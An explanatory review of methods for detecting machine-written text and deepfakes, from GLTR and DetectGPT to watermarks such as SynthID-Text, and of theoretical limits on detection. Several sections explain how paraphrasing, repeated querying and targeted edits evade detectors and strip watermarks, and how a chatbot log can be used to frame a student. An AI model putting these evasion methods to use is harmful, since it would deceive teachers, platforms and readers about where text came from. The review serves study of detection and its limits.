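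Human writing contains some red and purple, but machine text of that period was nearly all green and yellow because developers usually restrict a model to words near the top of its ranking. Without this limit, a model sometimes picks a very unlikely word and its text becomes incoherent. If a program chooses only among the 40 most likely words, and GLTR uses the same model to rank them, red and purple can't appear. People's success at spotting machine text rose from 54% to 72% when they could see the colours.

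GLTR was public from the start, and its demonstration page had 30,000 views in the first month. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that someone could evade it by making a program choose less likely words, but they expected this to make the text less coherent and so less convincing to human readers. This is an advantage over the blinking test, because adding blinks made a deepfake more convincing. But GLTR also depends on knowing roughly which model wrote the text, and *DeepTrust* (2022) notes that it does worse on text from models unlike its own.

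### Grover and the argument for releasing generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that publishing a generator helps the defence against machine-written fake news. They built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a headline, and then tuned several models to tell its articles from human ones. A detector built from Grover itself reached 92% accuracy, while the best detector built from another model reached 73%.

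Their explanation was that a model always continues human-written text during training, but has to continue its own words when it generates an article, so small oddities build up. Restricting the model to likely words reduces these oddities but makes the text unnaturally predictable. A detector with a design similar to the generator's is good at finding both kinds of trace. If that holds generally, defenders need access to the strongest generators, and a laboratory that keeps its generator private also keeps the best detector from everyone else.

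*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) points out that other researchers got strong results with RoBERTa, a language model that doesn't generate text, which contradicts the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own output. According to a timeline by OpenAI, the Grover team did not release the larger versions of Grover when it first presented the model.

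### What OpenAI released with GPT-2

OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-2, a general-purpose language model announced in February 2019. Fearing fake news and automated abuse, it published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published text samples from all four versions in May. So researchers could train detectors for the largest model six months before anyone outside the company could freely use it.

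OpenAI published a detector based on RoBERTa with the final release and said it was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate. If the detector were wrong about 5% of human texts and 5% of machine texts, and one text in 100 came from a machine, about five out of six flagged texts would be human. The Next Web quoted OpenAI as saying that this was "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and that people should combine the detector with other evidence. The detector also did badly on other kinds of text. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda and found that detectors had low accuracy on the result.

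OpenAI published the detector to support research on detection, "although this does let adversaries with access better evade detection". Nicks and colleagues later trained their model to evade it, using the fact that anyone could download the detector and run it as often as they liked. Publication also let outsiders such as Saito and colleagues establish that the detector misses most text from newer models.

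Solaiman and colleagues rejected "security through obscurity" for GPT-2 itself because motivated people could rebuild the largest version. OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. Whether the same reasoning applies to a detector depends on how hard the detector is to rebuild.

### The case for withholding a detector

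Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley who examines disputed images for courts and news organisations, favours a compromise he calls "semi-transparency". In 2020 he said in "The deepfake detective", an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*, that his group would publish papers describing its methods but withhold the code and data. Vetted journalists would upload videos through a closed website. He wanted mainly to take sophisticated deepfakes "out of the hands of the amateurs" and did not expect to stop deepfakes altogether.

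Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, applied this policy to a detector for fake videos of Zelenskyy. They took 40 measurements of his face, arms and voice, and calculated how strongly each of the 780 possible pairs varied together in every ten seconds of video. One of the most distinctive pairs is his right elbow and right shoulder, because he tends to gesture with his left arm and let the right one hang. The detector made no mistakes on the fakes, but its test included only about three minutes of deepfakes of Zelenskyy himself.

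They withheld the trained detector "so as to slow counterattacks" and offered it to reputable news and government agencies. In their data statement, they wrote more specifically that they feared an adversary could use the detector "to evaluate the realism of fake videos". Nicks and colleagues later used OpenAI's detector in this way.

This may not protect much. The paper lists the measurements, names the software that takes them and reports which pairs matter most, and the training videos came from YouTube and the Ukrainian president's website. A competent team could quickly build something close to the detector. The stronger protection in 2022 was that video generators produced only one or a few frames at a time and could not reproduce habits that stretch over ten seconds. That obstacle has since weakened. In a January article from the University at Buffalo (2026), Lyu describes systems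 that capture how a person moves, sounds and speaks.

Lyu himself argued for a shorter delay. In 2018 he said his team had a better detection method than blinking but, as Sophos reported, told a reporter he would "rather hold off at least for a little bit" to keep a small lead over forgers. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) observe that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity. A bank that blocks a scam for six months before the criminals work out how has still prevented six months of losses. A secret detector can likewise be useful even if everyone expects it to become known.

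### The case for publishing it

Developers tend to overestimate their own detectors, and outside tests can correct them. In 2020 Facebook ran a contest for detecting deepfakes, with a million-dollar prize. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the contest was right about 83% of the time. On videos from real users, it was right about 57% of the time and fell to 905th place. The contest's winner scored about 65% on the users' videos, where guessing would score 50%. Leibowicz and colleagues stress that nobody had made the users' videos to fool detectors, so a determined forger could presumably have fooled them more often.

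Developers can allow outside testing without publishing a detector by giving trusted testers access under contract. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with fairness to the accused. If someone calls a politician's speech fake because he hardly blinks, he can reply that people blink less when they read. A student who receives only a score of 98% from a commercial detector has no stated reason to dispute. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that withholding the reasons will also reduce the public's trust in the verdict. But disclosing the details an innocent person needs to contest a verdict also helps a guilty person avoid detection next time.

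Secrecy also tends to fail once many people use a detector. Suppose a social network automatically labels deepfakes, and its detector catches 99.9% of them. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger who keeps uploading slightly altered copies will need an average of about 1,000 attempts to get one through, without ever seeing the detector's code. This assumes that each copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance. In reality, small changes might never work, or the forger might learn from the results and need far fewer attempts. A platform, unlike a company that sells scores, can reveal less by acting after a delay or publishing only totals, but the fake then circulates without a label in the meantime.

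The more people can use a detector, the easier it becomes to get around, a conflict that Leibowicz and colleagues call the "detection dilemma". After workshops with ten experts from the media, technology companies and human rights groups, they proposed giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations and weaker ones to a wider circle. Someone would have to decide which organisations to trust, and they worry that newsrooms in poorer countries would be left out. The proposal suits rare, high-stakes cases, such as a video of a president surrendering, but not a school that wants to check every essay.

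### When everyone knows the rule

In computer science, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for classifying people, and a "Contestant", who can change his features at a cost before the Jury sees them. If *f*(*y*) is the value to the Contestant of the verdict on features *y*, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing his real features *x* into *y*, he chooses the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). The Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the original *x*, so it must choose a rule that still works after people have changed their features.

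A hypothetical detector scores essays from 0 to 100 for how human they seem. Before anyone edits, machine essays score at most 50 and human essays at least 60, so a pass mark of 55 separates them perfectly. If passing is worth $10 to whoever submits the essay, and each extra point costs 50 cents in editing, anyone will pay for up to 20 extra points.

| Essay | Score before editing | Cost of reaching 55 | Cost of reaching 71 |
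|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine essay | 40 | $7.50 | $15.50 |
| Most human-like machine essay | 50 | $2.50 | $10.50 |
| Most machine-like human essay | 60 | $0 | $5.50 |
| Typical human essay | 75 | $0 | $0 |

Once people know the pass mark is 55, both machine essays get through. If the mark is raised to 71, neither is worth editing, while every human essay can still pass. The detector again classifies every essay correctly, even though everybody knows how it works. But people whose natural style scores between 60 and 71 now have to edit their essays to pass as human.

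In this example, the cost depends only on the starting and final scores. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning a rule with close to the lowest possible error for a class of such "separable" costs. They also show that finding the best rule is computationally intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable.

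The model assumes that people know the rule and respond in the way that suits them best. It also assumes that the Jury knows how hard the changes are for them to make, and that editing an essay doesn't change whether it counts as machine-written.

### When the owner hides the rule

Banks rarely reveal exactly how they score applicants for credit. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that people know the rule used to classify them, and suppose instead that people try to learn it, for instance from what happened to others. They define the *price of opacity* as the error of a gaming-resistant rule when it is hidden minus its error when it is public. They also give a condition that guarantees a positive price, in which case the owner does better by revealing the rule.

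The essay example shows how that can happen. Suppose the owner keeps the pass mark of 71 secret, and people guess from their friends' results that it is about 65. Someone whose essay scores 60 spends $2.50 to raise it to 65, and the detector still flags it. Someone whose essay scores 68 sees no need to edit and is flagged too. Both would have paid to reach 71 had they known the real mark. The machine essays fail whether or not the mark is secret, so secrecy only adds false positives. If a fifth of human essays score between 60 and 71, and half of all essays are human, the error rate rises from zero to 10%.

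Hiding a lenient rule can work better. If the pass mark is 55 and people with machine essays believe it is 45, they stop editing too early and fail, while human writers pass without any effort. But if the real mark leaks, every machine essay that starts at 35 or above can be edited to pass. An owner who relies on this secrecy needs to be confident it will last, which is hard when thousands of people can query the detector.

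The cost of editing is an input to both models, and their conclusions depend heavily on it. If a program that rewords text cuts the cost from 50 cents a point to 5 cents, $10 buys 200 points on a 100-point scale. No pass mark would then keep machine essays out. Hiding the mark wouldn't help, because anyone who knows roughly what raises the score could afford to aim for 100.

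## 2023: paraphrase attacks and the argument that detection must eventually fail

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within three months researchers and companies had released several new detectors. Editing text to evade a detector became much easier in 2023, because programs could by then reword whole paragraphs without losing their meaning. The accuracy figures from that year describe models that are long out of date, but *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether machine text can be detected at all.

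### DetectGPT

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) started from a guess about how small changes in wording affect a passage's probability. A language model tends to choose words to which it assigns a high probability, so changing a few words in a passage it wrote will usually make the passage less probable according to that model. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so the same small changes to a person's passage may make it either more or less probable.

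The test has three steps:

1. A program blanks out random pairs of words until about 15% of the passage is gone, and a second model fills the gaps. It does this 100 times.
2. The suspected model calculates the log-probability of the original and of each altered version.
3. If the original's log-probability is far enough above the average of the altered versions, the detector flags the passage.

DetectGPT, which needs no training examples, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a freely available model. The best earlier method of this kind reached 0.81. DetectGPT also worked on German news, where detectors trained on English failed. However, it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and ChatGPT did not provide them.

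The approach has become less effective. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a faster successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), on passages from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found an AUROC of only about 0.7.

### What rewording did to the detectors

DetectGPT depends on exact wording, so paraphrasing is an obvious threat to it. To test this, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing model. They trained it on matching paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels. They then had three language models continue Wikipedia articles and used the paraphrasing model to reword each continuation once.

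With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 passages from 70.3% to 4.6%. The detection rate for a watermark fell less, from 100% to 57.2%. At least 88% of the paraphrases scored higher for similarity of meaning than human paraphrases typically do.

In a second experiment, the models wrote long answers to questions. The table shows detection rates before and after the heaviest rewording, at a 1% false-positive rate.

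| Method | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, reworded | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Search of stored outputs | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 96.2% |

DetectGPT was useless against GPT-3.5, the strongest of the three models, even on text that had not been reworded. Rewording hardly affected OpenAI's classifier on GPT-3.5's answers, but it cut the classifier's detection rate on the Wikipedia passages from 30.0% to 15.6%.

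This attack required no knowledge of the detectors, so keeping them secret would not have stopped it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured how much an attacker gains from querying a detector. They used a weaker paraphraser on GPT-2 text and tested the result with OpenAI's 2019 detector, again at a 1% false-positive rate. A single rewording lowered the detection rate from 100% to about 92%. When they made ten versions of each passage and kept the one the detector scored as most human, the rate fell to 80%.

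### Searching the provider's log

Krishna and colleagues also proposed the defence in the last row of the table. A company that runs a chatbot stores everything the chatbot writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company searches this log for the closest match and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Rewording keeps most of the meaning, so a reworded text should still resemble its source.

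They tried two measures of similarity. One compares numerical summaries of what two passages mean. The other, a standard search formula called BM25, counts the words the passages share and gives more weight to rare ones. BM25 worked better, presumably because a paraphrase keeps most names and technical terms.

The logs behind the table held only 3,000 answers each. In a test with 15 million stored passages, BM25 found 97.3% of reworded passages modelled on old books and 80.4% of those modelled on Wikipedia. It needed passages of about 50 words to work well, and found fewer than a quarter of those with only 20 words.

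Publishing this method reveals little that helps an attacker, because the log stays private. Anyone could download OpenAI's 2019 detector and run it on their own computer, but nobody outside a company can reconstruct its log, so an attacker who wants feedback has to query the company. The company can limit the number of queries, serve only verified teachers, or watch for users who submit repeated versions of the same text.

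Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the log is the key. One weakness of this key is that the company can't replace it after a leak, and a leak would expose its users' conversations.

When Sadasivan and colleagues reworded passages five times in succession, the search's detection rate fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. The rewording also lost some of the content. In a small study of the same paraphraser, raters gave about 70% of its passages one of the top two marks on a five-point scale for preserving content.

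### Where a log falls short

A company can search only for text its own models wrote, so a school would need every provider to cooperate, and each search would add its own false positives. Ten searches that each flag 1% of human essays could together flag almost 10% of them. Even with every provider's cooperation, the searches would miss text from models whose weights anyone can download, because no company logs what people generate by running those models on their own computers.

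Krishna and colleagues estimated that a log of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would grow by about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Accuracy is a harder problem than storage, because a bigger log contains more passages that happen to resemble an innocent text. When the log grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, the detection rate on Wikipedia-style text fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. ChatGPT was receiving about 2 billion visits a month. If every further fifteenfold increase lowered the rate by the same 9.6 points, the rate would be about 63% for a log of 2 billion passages. This extrapolation is crude, and better search methods might detect much more. A teacher could also search only the weeks when students were writing the assignment.

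Privacy is another obstacle. The company has to keep conversations that some users want deleted, and its answers to one person's queries may reveal something about what others wrote. Krishna and colleagues suggest answering only yes or no and restricting access to trusted users. They also argue that European data protection law allows the company to override deletion requests temporarily for the sake of detection, though many users would surely dispute this.

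A log can also incriminate an innocent person. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a malicious teacher could ask a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase would enter the log, and a later search would match the student's original to it. The attack worked every time in their experiments. The same could happen without malice if a student asked a chatbot to correct the grammar of her own essay.

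### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that there is a limit to how well any detector can judge a text by its wording. The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine writes something in the set and the probability that a person does. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

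The texts that a detector flags are one such set. For that set, the two probabilities are the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and their difference can't exceed TV, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, is also the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. The area under the highest curve that the inequality allows gives

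AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.5, even the best possible detector misses about half of machine texts if it can flag at most 1% of human texts.

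Real detectors will do worse than these figures. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, if machine and human authorship are equally likely beforehand, the ideal detector chooses whichever source is more likely to have produced the text. To do that, it must know the probability of the text under each source, and nobody can calculate that probability for human writing.

Krishna and colleagues wrote that their log search "directly contradicts" this result, but it is more accurate to say that the limit doesn't restrict the search. A company with a log knows which texts its model has written. That list is tiny compared with all possible texts, so a person will rarely match a long entry by chance, however human the model's prose is. Given the log, the distance between human and model text is close to 1.

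### How small differences add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied the following month in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the bound but pointed out that it applies to a single sample, whereas a detector can often examine many samples from the same source.

Suppose a punctuation habit appears in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. For a single sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and the habit is nearly worthless as evidence. But in 1,000 sentences, a machine will use it about 550 times and a person about 450 times. If the sentences are independent, a detector that labels a text machine-written when the habit appears more than 500 times will misclassify less than 1% of texts from either source.

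In general, if *δ* is the TV for one sample and *n* is the number of independent samples, the combined distance is at least

1 − 2e^(−*nδ*²/2).

With *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, the exponent is −5 and the combined distance is at least 0.987. The number of samples needed grows with 1/*δ*², as does the number of CAPTCHAs a website needs to set in a row.

In a much shorter text, such as a 40-sentence student essay, the machine would use the habit about 22 times and a person about 18, and chance variation would often hide the difference. A detector allowed to flag at most 1% of human essays would catch only about 13% of machine ones.

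Chakraborty and colleagues were thinking of cases such as a suspected Twitter bot, which may have thousands of posts. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two independent passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Mixed authorship weakens the effect. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the calculation to machine text that is partly human-like. If half of the text is human-like, the difference a detector can use halves, and the detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee.

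### Whether one author's sentences are independent

The calculation treats each human sentence as an independent sample of human writing in general, but the sentences in an essay share the habits of the one person who wrote them.

Suppose half of all people use the punctuation habit in 35% of their sentences and the other half use it in 55%. The human average is still 45%, so the TV for one sentence is still 0.1. But people in the second group use the habit exactly as often as the machine. With a million sentences from one of them, a detector could measure the author's rate very precisely but still couldn't determine whether the author was human. The combined distance therefore can never exceed 0.5, however long the text is.

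Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to sentences that depend on one another. They divide a text into groups, such as topics, with dependence inside each group but none between groups. Under their formula, detection then requires more sentences but is still guaranteed to succeed eventually, provided the text has enough separate groups. If all the sentences belong to one group and the strength of dependence (measured from 0 to 1) is above half the TV, the guarantee does not hold for a text of any length. In the example with a TV of 0.1, that means any strength above 0.05.

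*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) raises a related objection, that the original bound and the reply both assume a single, known distribution of human writing. Students write in many different ways, and a teacher may have only one essay to judge. Earlier work known to be the student's own would help by showing how that student usually writes.

### Whether models are converging on human writing

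The bound shows that detection fails if TV approaches zero. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that this happens as models improve and offered some evidence for it, but the bound itself doesn't show it.

Total variation (TV) can't be measured directly for real prose because there are far too many possible texts, so the researchers estimated it. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group's label, and compared the resulting sequences from GPT-2 with those from web pages. The estimated TV fell steadily with each larger version of GPT-2. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to imitate web text. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback might weaken any link between a model's ability and its closeness to human writing. Xu and colleagues found that detectors mistook text from base models for human writing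 far more often than text from tuned models, which is consistent with this suggestion.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the pessimistic view and describes long-term convergence with human writing as the goal of training. That is a fairly accurate description of the first stage of training. But few customers would want a chatbot that faithfully reproduced human writing, because it would also reproduce people's spelling mistakes, digressions and bad explanations.

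Excellent prose can also be easy to detect. Suppose a model writes exactly as 5% of people do. Its sentences would all seem natural to readers, yet TV would be 0.95, because the other 95% of people write in ways that the model never does. Some evidence suggests that machine text is narrow in this way. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured how much texts differ from one another and found an average distance of 0.30 between machine texts and 0.47 between human ones. In a separate collection that included text altered to evade detection, the difference in variety was larger, but the average distance between human and machine texts was only about half as great as in the first.

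Tests on successive generations of models give no clear answer:

- *LLMTrace* (2025) found no sign that newer models were harder to detect. One of its detectors even did better on them, but its training data contained few examples from the older, smaller models, which probably explains the difference.
- *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) asked three generations of language models to act as detectors. The second generation classified about 62% of texts correctly when the machine texts came from the first two generations, and about 58% when they came from the newest. The newest detectors performed much better overall, though they too found the newest texts hardest.

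Neither study measures total variation distance (TV). If a detector catches 60% of machine texts and flags 5% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.55 for those texts. If a detector fails, a better one might still find a difference, so the failure doesn't prove that machine and human writing have converged.

### False accusations of non-native writers

In the example of the model that writes like 5% of people, the ideal detector would flag all of those people. Its false-positive rate would be 5% overall but 100% for them.

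Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found such uneven errors in practice. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as machine-generated. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and only two were flagged by none.

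The likely reason is that many detectors of the time classified predictable text as machine-generated. Someone writing in a second language tends to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, so a language model can predict the next word more easily. The 18 essays that every detector flagged were significantly more predictable than the rest.

Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native writers' TOEFL essays, and the false-positive rate dropped to 11.77%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. The same weakness can help people cheat. The detectors flagged up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT revised their style.

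The experiment was small, and the two groups of essays differed in the task and the writers' ages as well as their first language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, so the figures are weak evidence about later products. But the rewriting experiment supports the explanation, because it changed the word choices in the same essays. To rule out this problem, a school needs a detector's false-positive rate for each kind of student it teaches, not just the average.

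### OpenAI withdraws its classifier

OpenAI released a free classifier on January 31, 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier correctly flagged 26% of machine texts in a "challenge set" of English examples and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision.

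Those rates are poor even when no one tries to evade the classifier. If 200 of 1,000 essays were machine-generated, it would flag 52 of them along with 72 human essays, so more than half of the flagged essays would be human-written. Under the bound, the 17-percentage-point difference between the rates shows only that TV was at least 0.17 for the texts in that set.

OpenAI took the classifier offline on July 20, citing "its low rate of accuracy", not evasion, and said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from. The failure of one classifier doesn't show that detection is impossible. In January, OpenAI had written that developers could retrain classifiers on successful attacks, but that it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

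Universities were already using other detectors on a large scale. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks, had run its detector on 65 million essays in three months. If students had written nearly all of those essays themselves, a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 650,000 of them.

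## 2022 to 2026: watermarks and signatures that rely on a secret key

The classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 relied on traces that a model leaves by accident, and nobody can calculate in advance how often human writing contains them. A company that runs a model can also add a trace deliberately, designed so that this frequency can be calculated. By late 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had text watermarks. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs in response to a European law.

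### The green-list watermark

Language models write one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, adjust the scores just before the draw:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
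2. The generator puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the new scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The list of green tokens changes at every position, so the model doesn't consistently favour particular words in a way a reader would notice. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If a red word has a probability of 99.9%, that probability only falls to about 99.3%. An earlier version in the same paper banned red tokens outright, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

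The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Take γ = 0.5 and treat each word as one token. A 200-word text without the watermark should contain about 100 green words. If it contains 140, z = 40/√50 ≈ 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with z above 4, which chance alone would produce about three times in 100,000.

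Now suppose someone replaces half of the words at random. About 70 of the 140 green words remain, and about 50 of the 100 replacements are green by chance. That makes 120, and z drops to 2.8, below the threshold. But if someone does the same to an 800-word text, about 480 of its words are green and z is 5.7 again.

This arithmetic ignores the fact that the list for each word depends on the word before it, so replacing one word also scrambles the test for the next. If half the words are replaced at random, only a quarter of the words are left unchanged and still follow their original word. The expected count in the 200-word text is then 110, z is 1.4, and a text needs about 3,200 words to get back to 5.7. The simpler figures apply when someone rewrites one continuous half of the text.

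Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token news-style passages written by a small open model, using a threshold of z > 4. The passages contained an average of 159.5 green tokens each. In most of the missed passages, the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

The low false-positive rate follows from the random lists, whereas a classifier's depends on a sample of human writing. Plain vocabulary or simple grammar therefore should not make a human-written essay look machine-generated, which was a problem with the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested on non-native writers. Repetition can still cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that uses the name fifty times will collect fifty green tokens, so the detector should count each repeated pair only once.

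### Choosing words without changing the odds

The green list changes the model's probabilities, and a large δ can make the writing worse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a scheme in autumn 2022 that avoids this. In his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he writes that he never published a paper on it because the field had moved on by the time he sat down to write one.

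His scheme uses the key and the last few tokens to give every candidate for the next token a number *u* between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. For each candidate, the software computes *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns it, and picks the candidate with the highest result. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. With *u* = 0.3 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the results are 0.13 and 0.57, so the software writes "grey". Over many different keys, it would still write "overcast" 60% of the time.

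The tokens that the software picks tend to have high values of *u*. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) gives Aaronson's test, which adds up −log(1 − *u*) over all the tokens in a text. Without the watermark, each token contributes 1 on average. With it, a token that had a probability of one half contributes 1.5 on average, and one that had a probability of a tenth contributes about 2.9. A token that was certain still contributes 1 on average, because the software had no other token to pick. A text made of 200 choices between two equally likely tokens therefore has an expected total of 300 with the watermark and 200 without it. The standard deviation without the watermark is about 14, so the expected total for the watermarked text is about seven standard deviations above chance.

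OpenAI built a working version but did not put it into ChatGPT. Aaronson writes that the company's leaders mostly feared losing customers to a rival whose text had no watermark. They had some grounds for this fear. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023 said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't, according to a report on internal documents quoted by Willison (2024). In a separate survey that month, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one.

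### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind was the first large laboratory to use such a scheme at scale. Its SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in October 2024, picks each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times, and pairs them off. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a new value of 0 or 1 for every token. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The last candidate becomes the next token.

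When two different words compete, the winner has the value 1 three times out of four, instead of half the time. A match between two copies of the same word carries no information. The detector averages these values over all the rounds and tokens in a text, and an average clearly above one half suggests that the text is watermarked.

Google tested whether its SynthID-Text watermark affected quality by applying it to part of the traffic to its chatbot Gemini and comparing users' ratings. Across about 20 million responses, the shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down showed no statistically significant difference. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites this result because Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and adds that raters in a controlled comparison saw no difference either. Google's trial didn't measure how well the watermark withstands editing.

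Some critics of Anthropic's decision assumed that a hidden pattern must spoil the prose. Aaronson replied that the watermark has no original text to spoil, because the model was already going to choose at random among many equally good versions. His answer fits schemes that change only the source of the randomness, but it fits the green list less well.

### What cryptographers have proved

If a scheme derives its choices from only the key and the last few words, the same few words always produce the same choices. Someone who sends the same request repeatedly might notice that the answers vary too little. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Christ, Gunn and Zamir removed this weakness. Their software writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness until it is practically unique. It then combines the opening with the key to generate the random numbers for the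 rest of the answer, so these numbers almost never repeat.

"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program without the key can tell watermarked answers from unmarked ones, however many it requests. Users therefore cannot notice any loss of quality, because that would be a way of telling the two apart. For the same reason, nobody can learn which words the watermark favours by collecting many answers.

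The proof doesn't cover edited text. In the simplest version, changing one word of the opening changes all the random numbers, so the detector can't find the watermark in the rest of the text. Someone can also remove a watermark without knowing it is there, by rewording the text. The scheme also can't mark a short answer or one with only one correct wording.

### How much editing a watermark withstands

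An evader who knew every green list could remove the watermark with fewer changes than someone who replaces words blindly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 green tokens. Such an evader who changes 200 tokens can turn those and the 200 that follow them red, but the remaining 600 green tokens still give z = 6.3. To remove the watermark from a long text, the evader has to change about a quarter of the tokens.

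A paraphrasing program can reword a passage in seconds, and in tests by Krishna and colleagues a single rewording hid the watermark in over 40% of passages. But paraphrases by people and programs tend to keep some phrases of the original, and longer texts keep more of them, which makes the watermark easier to detect. Even after thorough rewording by hand, a green-list watermark can be detected once the text reaches about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

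OpenAI's published results for its new watermark, textGrain, are less encouraging. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those with 400. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. The 17% in the headline is the detection rate after someone changes a quarter of the words.

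If each word carried its part of the signal independently, losing a quarter of the words would lower a detection rate of 80% to about 50%. The observed fall was much steeper, as would be expected if each edit also spoils the test for the words after it, which happens in the green-list scheme.

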